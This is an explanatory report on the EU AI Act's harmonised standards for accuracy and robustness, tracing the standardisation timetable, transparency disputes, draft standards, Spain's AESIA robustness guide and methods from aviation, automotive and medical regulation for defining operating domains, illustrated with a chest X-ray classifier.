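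About a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. DIN opened separate projects for accuracy and robustness eighteen months later, and these criticisms may have contributed to the split.

The first AI Act standard to pass the final assessment was EN 18286, on quality management. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission had earlier considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but decided against it because it differs fundamentally from the AI Act in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system.

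EN 18286 changes little for robustness, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that it "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have an organised system of procedures, including procedures for testing. A company can follow the standard and be presumed to comply with Article 17 even if its classifier misses most cases of oedema at a new hospital. Quality management was probably also easier to standardise than robustness, because a committee can describe the procedures a company needs without agreeing on how to measure performance or how far it may fall.

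### The timetable and the fallback

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. The duties begin on those dates even if no robustness standard exists.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that its public enquiry would start within weeks, and the Commission cited it about a year later. If the enquiry on Part 5 opened in January 2027 and the remaining steps took as long, citation would come around the end of 2027. By then, Article 15 would already apply to providers of recruitment software. The X-ray company would have about seven months left to compare its finished product with the new standard, run any missing tests and rewrite its documentation.

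On this timetable the request would also expire first, on 28 February 2027. The Commission can extend it, as it did when it replaced the 2023 request. Without an extension or a new request, a later standard might lack a legal basis for citation, because EU law defines a harmonised standard as one that a standards body has adopted in response to a Commission request.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the requested standards are late, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. Following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. Common specifications are somewhat more binding, however, because a provider who chooses another method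 must justify that it is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it repeals the corresponding specifications.

CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline in the request, so the lateness condition is met for robustness. But in February 2026 the European Commission was not planning to use Article 41. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help the X-ray company plan its tests, but it would not create a presumption of conformity. The company would still have to persuade an assessor that its choice of hospitals, metrics and thresholds was good enough.

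### Who writes the standards

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's 143 members. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission points to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched two months later. In its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

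The two counts may differ because they covered different people, or because some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

The Commission also defends a central role for industry, arguing that technical specifications require technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a fair point for robustness, since a committee without people who have built and tested AI systems could easily write a test that is impossible to run. But the companies that help write the test will also have to pass it, and choosing a threshold is partly a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

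Before the Commission's first request, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing such rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

Consumer and trade union organisations provide some counterweight to industry. The EU gives yearly operating grants averaging €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their standards work in all fields, including AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process.

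### Who may read the drafts

CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the participating bodies. Outsiders can comment on a draft standard when it reaches public enquiry. If CEN and CENELEC then skip the formal vote, outsiders first see the text too late for their comments to change the first edition.

The legal argument over access depends on *Public.Resource.Org*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice from 5 March 2024. The Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The European Commission says this applies only once a standard is cited, because an uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity. On that reading, the public has a right of access to EN 18286 but not to a working draft of Part 5. The Commission also argues that it must refuse access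 to preparatory papers, including minutes and experts' contributions, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. It relied partly on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment under which harmonised standards count as part of EU law and the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

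The European Commission changed its account of its own role during the dispute. In January 2025 it denied responsibility for the content of the standards and for how the standards bodies develop them. In its reply of February 2026, it acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

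The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied on transparency. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had left open whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and participant lists.

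Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of the decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), there was no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman published a statement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), on 27 November. The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission's February reply, which predates them, gives little reason to expect that it will release working drafts voluntarily.

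### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Four years from the first AI request would be May 2027. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. Companies could also use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity, which might help a provider who needs robustness tests before the final standard is ready.

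The proposal also touches on the transparency dispute. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) reports that the proposal includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, and names uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that built up under the old regulation. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three small-business organisations welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so the reform will probably come too late to speed up the first robustness standard.

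## What the draft standards and official guidance ask of providers

The company that sells the X-ray classifier cannot yet read the robustness standard, which will matter most to it. Other drafts are further along, and online catalogues show their opening pages for free and sell the rest. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a detailed official guide that anyone can read in full, but the guide has no legal force.

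| Document | Subject | Freely available text | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | A two-sentence scope | Not public |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Title and project record | Not public |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision | Contents list and opening clauses | No pass mark in the free pages |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language systems | Brief description in prEN 18281 | Not public |
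| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Brief mention in prEN 18281 | Not public |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Contents list, scope and definitions | The provider |
| AESIA guide | Robustness | Full text | The provider |

### The accuracy and robustness parts

According to the standards tracker StandICT.eu, Part 4 of the trustworthiness series will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on accuracy and is "not specific to any particular sector". The requirements matter because, as the Joint Research Centre points out, a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. But a text written for every sector is unlikely to specify how many cases of oedema the company's classifier may miss.

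According to DIN's entry, the earlier draft that combined accuracy and robustness was to include a method to "contextualize" the general requirements for particular stakeholders, domains or applications. The scope of Part 4 does not mention this method. The committee may simply have adopted a shorter template, since StandICT.eu describes the transparency and accuracy parts in the same words. But if the committee has dropped the method, the company loses the passage most likely to explain how to turn a general duty into a test at a particular kind of hospital.

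DIN gives no scope for Part 5, on robustness, but its project record assigns the part to Working Group 4, which DIN also lists for accuracy. Sharing a group makes it less likely that the robustness and accuracy experts will each assume the other is covering a fall in accuracy at new hospitals. A different draft, prEN 18282, covers deliberate attacks. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry for it lists data poisoning and adversarial examples, among other threats.

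The Joint Research Centre's 2024 brief is the best public indication of what Parts 4 and 5 ought to contain, although it gives its authors' views and not an official Commission position. For accuracy, the brief recommends general requirements that make providers show that their own choices of metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective", and it does not expect the standard to fix these for every system. For robustness, it recommends that the standard set criteria for choosing measures and define the technical conditions and environments for testing. Defining the test conditions would help most with distribution shift. The provider would still choose its metric and tolerance, but the standard could, for example, require it to test on scanners that supplied no training images.

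### The computer vision draft

The free sample of prEN 18281, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes requirements. The contents list has 39 entries for metrics, from recall (the share of positive cases that a classifier correctly identifies) to measures of how well a system tracks moving objects.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. In the free sample pages, "shall" applies mostly to calculations. Providers must make every quantitative metric reproducible, guard against errors such as division by zero, and correct for imbalance in the test data. The sentence most relevant to distribution shift is only a recommendation, that test data "should be statistically representative of real-world operating conditions". A provider could therefore meet every requirement in these pages by testing only on X-rays from a single hospital. Clause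 8, which is not in the free sample, covers the size and diversity of test data and may be stricter.

One of the draft's remedies for imbalance is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on sick and healthy patients. At Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1%, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. However, balanced accuracy stays the same when only the base rate changes, so it would not reveal that most alarms are false at a hospital where pneumonia is rare. The company would also need to report the share of alarms that are correct.

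According to the draft's scope, its metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not by themselves guarantee stable performance under other conditions. CEN-CENELEC leave performance stability to the robustness standard, which they still cite by its old number, prEN 18229-2.

One metric in the draft measures shift directly. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, such as the training images and those from a new hospital. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and FID then compares how the features are distributed in the two sets. With a single feature, the usual formula reduces to

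FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the feature's mean and σ its standard deviation in each set. If the training images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the hospital's images have 13 and 3, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. Two identical distributions have a distance of zero.

The draft does not specify the distance above which a hospital counts as too different. FID is also calculated without the diagnoses, so it cannot detect concept shift or show whether the classifier makes more mistakes.

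The draft's FID formula also appears to contain an error. It omits a square and a factor of 2, so two identical sets of images would not score zero, as they should according to the accompanying text. Readers can point out such errors during the public enquiry. If this one remained in the final standard, anyone who reported FID under the standard would have to calculate it wrongly.

### Language systems, datasets and risk management

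For language systems such as recruitment software, CEN-CENELEC refer to ISO/IEC 23282, which they say covers evaluation methods "in a similar way" to the computer vision draft. The standard will therefore probably help a provider compare performance on, for example, CVs from two industries, but will probably not specify which industries to compare or how large a difference to accept.

The draft standard prEN 18284 covers the choice of test data, on which any claim about distribution shift depends. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as providing requirements and guidelines for datasets. The Joint Research Centre expects the data standard to give technical methods for measuring how representative a dataset is, and to define the evidence providers need to justify their choices. An assessor could then ask, for example, why a provider left out hospitals with portable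 scanners, even if the standard set no minimum number of hospitals.

According to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It gives providers a process for connecting a change in the data to possible harm. The X-ray company could treat an unfamiliar scanner as a hazard, a missed case of oedema as a hazardous situation and delayed treatment as the harm. It would then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, test the classifier, reduce the risk and judge whether the remaining risk meets its criteria.

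The contents list includes clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and information collected after release. An annex covers the evidence behind the acceptability criteria. Nothing in the scope forbids the company from accepting a 10% loss of sensitivity at new hospitals, but an assessor could ask for the evidence behind that figure.

The draft's list of indispensable references contains only Part 1 of the trustworthiness series, which now covers logging but not accuracy or robustness. A provider could therefore complete the risk management process without using the tests in the robustness standard. If JTC 21 does not add a reference to that standard, the company might keep two sets of tests, with different hospitals and pass marks.

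### AESIA's six-step assessment

AESIA developed its guide with companies and experts in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out the AI Act's requirements. The guide is a stopgap until the harmonised standards are available, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus.

AESIA treats robustness partly as preserving accuracy on inputs that are absent from the training and validation data but within the system's domain. This describes covariate shift inside the operating domain more directly than anything in Article 15. Providers assess robustness in six steps:

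1. Decide how robust the system needs to be, in which respects, and which metrics will show it.
2. Plan experiments that use statistical methods, mathematical proof, empirical methods or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the datasets, outputs and results.
4. Analyse the results against the metrics chosen in step 1.
5. Interpret the results across all the experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough and, if it is not, return to the step that can correct the problem.

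AESIA illustrates the procedure with software that ranks employees for promotion. The provider selects four properties: reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance. "Sensitivity" here means how much the output changes when the input changes, not the share of positive cases a classifier finds. The provider sets a threshold for each property, though AESIA suggests no values, and tests the software on data kept out of training.

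Step 6 lets providers revise the experiments, the data collection or the analysis and try again until they reach their goal. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but a pass obtained this way is weak evidence that the system works, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A final test on data not used in earlier attempts would avoid this problem. The records from step 3 would also help, because an assessor could count the failed attempts.

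The guide also allows providers to set some "threshold values" during development rather than in advance. AESIA may mean only the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. If AESIA also means acceptance thresholds, the advice conflicts with Article 9, which requires providers to define them before testing.

### Local and global robustness

AESIA distinguishes robustness around a particular input from robustness across a system's whole domain. A local property concerns one input, x₀, and a set of permitted changes to it. If f(x) is the system's answer to input x, the system is locally robust when

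f(x) = f(x₀) for every x that the permitted changes can produce.

In AESIA's example, a classifier that recognises a car in a photograph must still recognise it when the photograph is rotated by 5 degrees. The result applies only to that photograph, so AESIA recommends extending local tests as widely as possible across the domain. This also helps the provider find inputs that are much less robust than their neighbours.

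A global property holds for every valid input, so the provider must first define the valid range. This is easy for an applicant's years of experience but difficult for images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. AESIA considers local and global robustness equally important for high-risk systems and wants providers to verify both, taking into account the state of the art and the system's purpose and risks.

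Some local properties cannot hold globally. If inputs vary continuously and the system answers "car" for some and "not a car" for others, there must be a boundary where the answer changes. A tiny alteration can push an image just beside that boundary across it, so no useful classifier of this kind can be stable against small changes at every possible input. A global requirement has to take another form, for example that additional relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score.

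Local tests check stability rather than accuracy, so a classifier that answered "car" to every photograph would pass them all. Because these tests start from examples the provider already has, they also reveal little about how a system would perform at a hospital whose images are unlike any of those examples.

### What changing 5% of the words tests

AESIA illustrates local testing with software that detects false reports. The most serious error would be to classify a genuine report as false, because the authorities might then not deal with it properly. AESIA wants to prevent particular words from causing the software to misclassify a report.

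The provider in the example selects equal numbers of true and false complaints from its verification data. It then makes new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of general Spanish vocabulary. Finally, it compares the software's responses to the new versions with its responses to the originals. The test takes little effort and needs no new labels, and an assessor could repeat it if the provider kept the word list and the random settings. But AESIA does not specify how many versions to make or how much the output may change, so two providers could run the same test and draw different conclusions.

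Random changes are also an inefficient way to find dangerous keywords. Suppose the provider changes ten words in a 200-word complaint. If the software's decision depends on one of the original words, each new version has a 5% chance of replacing it, and there is a 36% chance that none of 20 versions does. Finding a word that triggers an error when added is harder still. If the provider draws replacements evenly from a list of 10,000 words, any particular word has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a new version. Deliberately inserting and removing suspicious words would test for such keywords far better.

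A changed answer may not be a mistake, because replacing "never" or the name of a stolen object can alter what the complaint means. Most random replacements will also produce sentences that nobody would write. The provider has to separate replacements that alter the meaning from those that don't before it can interpret the results.

AESIA adds a second check. The provider counts how often indicative words appear in a control group of complaints and uses those counts to build a function that classifies every complaint in the group correctly. The provider then compares the software's predictions with the function's, both inside and outside the group. Disagreements may point to complaints worth examining, but the function is not guaranteed to be right outside the control group.

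Neither check covers the larger changes that would occur in use. If people began to report a new kind of online fraud, or to fill in a web form instead of dictating to an official, their complaints would contain unfamiliar vocabulary throughout, not just a few random substitutions. These changes are covariate shifts, and the provider could test for them by keeping all complaints from one region or from the most recent year out of training and testing the software on those.

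The example cannot reveal prior probability shift either, because the provider fixes the proportion of false complaints at half. Suppose the software correctly flags 90% of false complaints and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. In the balanced sample, 90% of the flagged complaints are false. If only 5% of complaints are false in practice, that share drops to 32%, so about two-thirds of the people whose complaints are flagged have told the truth.

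Concept shift would be harder to find. People who invent complaints may learn which details make a story convincing, so that wording that once suggested honesty no longer does. The provider cannot detect this by altering old complaints, because they keep their old labels. It would need recent complaints that investigators had already resolved.

AESIA's promotion software is a more realistic example of changing data. The provider expects some employees' records to be incomplete, so the software alerts staff to these employees and produces an alternative ranking that uses estimates for the missing information. Because the estimates are based on employees with complete records, they may work well if the gaps are random, but not if most of the incomplete records belong to people from a newly acquired company who have had different careers.

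### General standards or a layer for each domain

The weaknesses of the false-report test support a broader argument by Tamponi and colleagues. They doubt that standards for all AI systems can specify robustness, because they think the relevant tests depend on the use case, the data and the model. Blur and bad weather matter for images, while typing errors and changes of style matter for text. The choice of metric also depends on which mistakes are tolerable. A filter that picks videos for children should reject some harmless ones if that keeps harmful ones out, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters.

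Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding more specific layers beneath them. Each domain would have a list of the changes its systems are likely to face, with their causes and possible remedies. For chest X-rays, the list might include portable scanners, older patients and new diagnostic rules. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of suitable tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it between formal revisions. Tamponi and colleagues warn that providers may comply only superficially without such detail.

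The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of general standards, supplemented for particular sectors or types of system only when necessary. It warns that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract. It also reports that JTC 21 has often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. The committee had listed 37 standardisation activities in 2024, and a separate robustness standard for each domain would require many more negotiations. General standards also protect people affected by systems that fit no established sector.

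The Joint Research Centre also wants these standards to be prescriptive and clear enough to apply to specific products. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination "hardly feasible". The computer vision draft, which appeared after their paper, partly supports their view. It is specific about tasks such as classifying or tracking objects, but its drafters deliberately left out the details of each use case. The basic classification metrics are therefore the same for software that sorts fruit and software that detects pneumonia.

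Still, a general standard can prescribe a procedure. It could require every provider to test on at least one site or period that supplied no training data, and to report the worst result. The site would be a hospital for the X-ray classifier, a region for the false-report software and an employer for a recruitment tool. An assessor could check compliance in all three cases. The rule could not specify which differences between sites matter most or how large a loss of performance is acceptable. Those decisions require domain knowledge, and the lists that Tamponi and colleagues propose would be most useful for making them.

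Providers' contributions to the repository would be informative only, so following them would not give a presumption of conformity. Someone would also have to vet the entries, since a company could promote a test that its own product passes. The repository could still influence the law indirectly. If a method in it became widely accepted practice, it would help define the state of the art that Article 8 requires providers to take into account.

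### The cost to small firms

Small firms could be at a disadvantage under either general or domain-specific standards. With a general standard, they have fewer documents to follow but must choose their own tests and defend those choices to an assessor. A large manufacturer has statisticians and regulatory staff for this, while a start-up may have to hire consultants. The Joint Research Centre wants requirements that are "clear, precise and actionable", to reduce the effort and uncertainty for smaller companies. Domain standards would leave them fewer decisions, but might require data that only large companies can obtain.

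The documents also cost money. The 16-page draft of one international standard on statistical tests for neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), sells from €76.70. The computer vision draft cannot be used alone because it relies on other documents for its task definitions and basic classification metrics.

These prices are probably small compared with the cost of collecting X-rays from several hospitals and paying radiologists to label them. Shared test data might therefore save a small company more than clearer wording would. Tamponi and colleagues want their repository to list suitable benchmarks and sandboxes, which can offer data and testing facilities. If hospitals supplied images for a common benchmark, a start-up could test its classifier on unfamiliar scanners without negotiating access to each hospital's records.

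## Defining the conditions a system must withstand

Before a provider can test robustness, it has to write down the conditions the system must withstand. It first turns the intended purpose into an operating domain, then lists the perturbations to test, which are specified changes to the inputs or their conditions.

Article 3 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's technical documentation, sales materials and public statements count as evidence of that use, as well as its instructions.

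### An operating domain for the X-ray classifier

Suppose the X-ray company describes its product as "software that helps radiologists find pneumonia on adult chest X-rays in European hospitals". An assessor could not derive a test from this description, because it doesn't specify scanners or disease rates. The company has to replace each general word with a list or a range. The table gives an example with invented values.

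| Entry | Declared range | Test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Four fixed and two portable models, with software versions | Images from each model, taken at hospitals that supplied no training images |
| View | Back to front and front to back | Separate results for each view |
| Patients | Men and women aged 18 and over, in four age bands | Separate results for each band and sex |
| Pneumonia rate | 1% to 35% of images | Share of correct alarms at both ends of the range |
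| Image quality | Three grades, from sharp to blurred but readable | Real images of each grade, plus sharp images blurred by set amounts |
| Excluded uses | Children; reading without a radiologist | Children's images, to check that the software withholds a score |

These entries need different kinds of evidence. The company needs real images for the scanner models, because adding noise to a clean image does not reproduce all the changes a portable machine introduces. The list should include software versions, since an update can change how the same scanner processes an image.

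The company usually needs no new images to test a different pneumonia rate, because it can calculate the share of correct alarms for any rate from its existing results. But if a hospital with few cases also sees milder ones, the company needs images from such a hospital.

Blur is easy to simulate, and the company can apply it in fixed steps to find where performance starts to fall. Radiologists should check the blurred images first. Otherwise the test might penalise the software for missing a disease that nobody could see.

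For excluded uses, the company tests whether the exclusion works in practice. It can submit children's X-rays and count how often the software gives a score anyway. It cannot use images to test the other exclusion, because how the hospital organises its work determines whether a radiologist reads the X-ray.

A complete test condition also needs a metric and a tolerance. "Robust to different scanners" could become: "On each listed scanner model, at hospitals that supplied no training images, sensitivity to pneumonia falls no more than five percentage points below its level on the original test set."

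Some harmful differences will never appear on such a list. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the models used the hospital to estimate the risk of pneumonia, and a company that listed only scanners, ages and image quality could have missed this. The table therefore requires testing at hospitals that supplied no training images, because a new hospital differs in many ways at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

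### Covering conditions singly and in combination

The company must then check that its test data cover the domain. The first five rows of the table list 6 scanners, 2 views, 4 age bands, 2 sexes and 3 quality grades. Six well-chosen images could include every value at least once. But the values can combine in 6 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288 ways, and six images cover about 2% of them. A test set could therefore include images from portable scanners and images of elderly patients, but none of an elderly patient X-rayed on a portable scanner.

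Experts can remove combinations that do not occur. If the two portable models only take front-to-back images, 48 combinations drop out and 240 remain. Showing a sensitivity of 80% with 95% confidence requires at least 14 pneumonia patients for each combination, or 3,360 in total. At a hospital where 1% of images show pneumonia, the company would still have to collect about 336,000 images, and more if the cases were unevenly spread across the combinations.

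A compromise that requires fewer images is to include every pair of values in at least one image. Scanner model and age band form the most pairs, 24, so the company needs at least 24 images. It could then collect enough patients for a proper measurement only where it has reason to expect trouble, such as front-to-back images of very ill patients. Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

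Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured combined coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, 2026). They described each encounter by five variables and divided each variable into bins: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds left until the closest approach and 9 for the system's previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

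The researchers then fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. Their existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 6,455 combinations, or 3.36%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations to cover the domain, but it shows that a large dataset can leave most of a domain untested.

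Next, the researchers used physics to remove encounters that could not become dangerous. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, so the aircraft can approach each other vertically at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With t seconds left, they can come within 100 feet of each other's altitude only if the current difference, in feet, is at most

h_max(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × t/60).

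Six seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 420 feet. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains a single data point. They note that this shows only that someone tested the combination, not that the system behaved correctly. Their claim to have kept every safety-relevant combination is open to question, because the method leaves out encounters in which an aircraft is moving away from the other, even though wrong advice could turn it back. Most of the reduction came from dropping two variables rather than from physics. This simplification narrowed the domain, so the results do not apply to an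 aircraft that meets another one climbing or descending.

### Aviation's two levels of domain

The aviation study responds to guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to define two domains. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole AI-based system, such as weather and geography. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the machine-learning part in more detail, and may add sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration. Developers must trace each ODD entry back to the corresponding entry in the operational domain, if there is one.

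For the X-ray classifier, the first domain would contain hospitals, patients and scanners, and the second would contain exposure, resolution and image compression. An assessor could then ask which exposure levels the portable scanners produce and whether the company tested the classifier at those levels.

EASA also lets the range of one entry depend on another. For example, the X-ray company could accept lower resolution for portable scanners than for fixed ones. Experts in both the wider system and the machine-learning part should review the entries, their ranges and their dependencies. The entries should include some that aren't naturally numerical, such as the weather in a camera image.

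EASA separates the check for completeness from the check for representativeness. Data are complete when they cover all parts of the domain. One suggested way to check this is to divide the domain into multidimensional boxes and count the data points in each, as in the VerticalCAS study. Data are representative when they follow the right distribution. A test set with many images from rare combinations is more complete but less representative, so the X-ray company might need one set to look for weak spots and another to estimate everyday performance.

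Both checks are difficult for images. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image, and that checking only simple properties such as brightness may be too shallow. It expects completeness checks to combine several methods and, in most cases, to require extensive expert judgement. EASA also wants developers to set requirements for choosing a technique before using it, so that they do not pick one that justifies the data they already have.

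The guidance is less helpful on how to define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the two domains and their links to the neural network a key remaining challenge.

The aviation rules are still developing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which apply to aviation through the sector's own law. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with little or no human supervision, and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggested questions for regulators to ask early, including where the boundaries of the domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases.

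### Triggering conditions on the road

Carmakers have a complementary method that starts from possible failures instead of a list of ranges. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that turns it into dangerous behaviour, here the low sun, a triggering condition.

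Engineers can search for triggering conditions by starting with a known weakness of the camera and asking which road situations would expose it, or by starting with situations from accident records and field tests and asking how the system would respond. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can test known scenarios directly, but finding unknown ones requires broader exploration, such as long drives on public roads or randomised simulation.

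ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in vehicles, particularly their safety requirements and the data used to train and test them. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard requires.

The X-ray company could start with the missed oedema cases that Chapagai and colleagues found at Stanford. Two possible triggering conditions are the front-to-back view, which was common there, and the cut-offs carried over from NIH data. To separate their effects, the company could compare both views at the same hospital with the same cut-off. If only the front-to-back images caused misses, it would add that view to its list of perturbations and look for other conditions that produce similar images.

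Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, contrast their data-centred approach to aviation with other sectors, such as self-driving cars, where developers typically build domains from scenarios. They describe how some developers of driving functions split a domain into smaller parts, each with its own limits on safety-relevant values, and link each part to particular validation tests. For the X-ray classifier, the emergency department and the outpatient clinic could be two such parts. Each has its own typical scanners, views and patients, so two realistic descriptions might be more useful than 240 abstract combinations.

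The search for triggering conditions cannot be exhaustive. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that self-driving cars from Waymo and Cruise still had unacceptable accidents after more than a million miles of evaluation. But the search does make developers consider situations outside their existing test data, whereas counting covered combinations cannot reveal a situation that depends on a variable left out of the count.

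### Medical devices and planned changes

An operating domain goes out of date when hospitals buy new scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers prepare for this with a "predetermined change control plan". Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

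The X-ray company might plan to add up to three scanner models. It would specify in advance how it would retrain the classifier, how many images from each new model it would test and how much sensitivity the classifier could lose. The impact assessment would cover side effects, such as worse performance on the old scanners. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other modifications can still require a new application.

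The AI Act leaves room for a similar arrangement. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3 limits this term to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe predetermined changes and how the system will stay compliant. Unlike the FDA, the Act does not set out what a plan should contain. The Medical Device Regulation also has its own rules on changes, so an update planned under the AI Act may still need approval as a change to a medical device.

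Medical regulation also shows how precise a test condition can be. EU specifications for diagnostic tests for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 set the number of experiments, the metrics to record and the thresholds to pass. Pouget and Zuhdi add that the specifications state whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test. The specifications can be this detailed because they cover a narrow group of products with a well-understood purpose.

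### What a general standard could borrow

A standard for all high-risk systems could adopt the structure of these methods. It could require every provider to:

- write down an operating domain and trace each entry to the intended purpose;
- state which ranges depend on each other;
- turn each entry into a test condition with a metric and a tolerance;
- report which values and combinations the test data cover, and list the gaps;
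- search for triggering conditions and record the results;
- describe planned changes to the domain and the tests that will accompany them.

The standard's writers do not need to know anything about X-rays to require any of this. An assessor could check that each document exists and that the tests match the entries, which would be a clear improvement on Article 15, which does not mention the operating domain.

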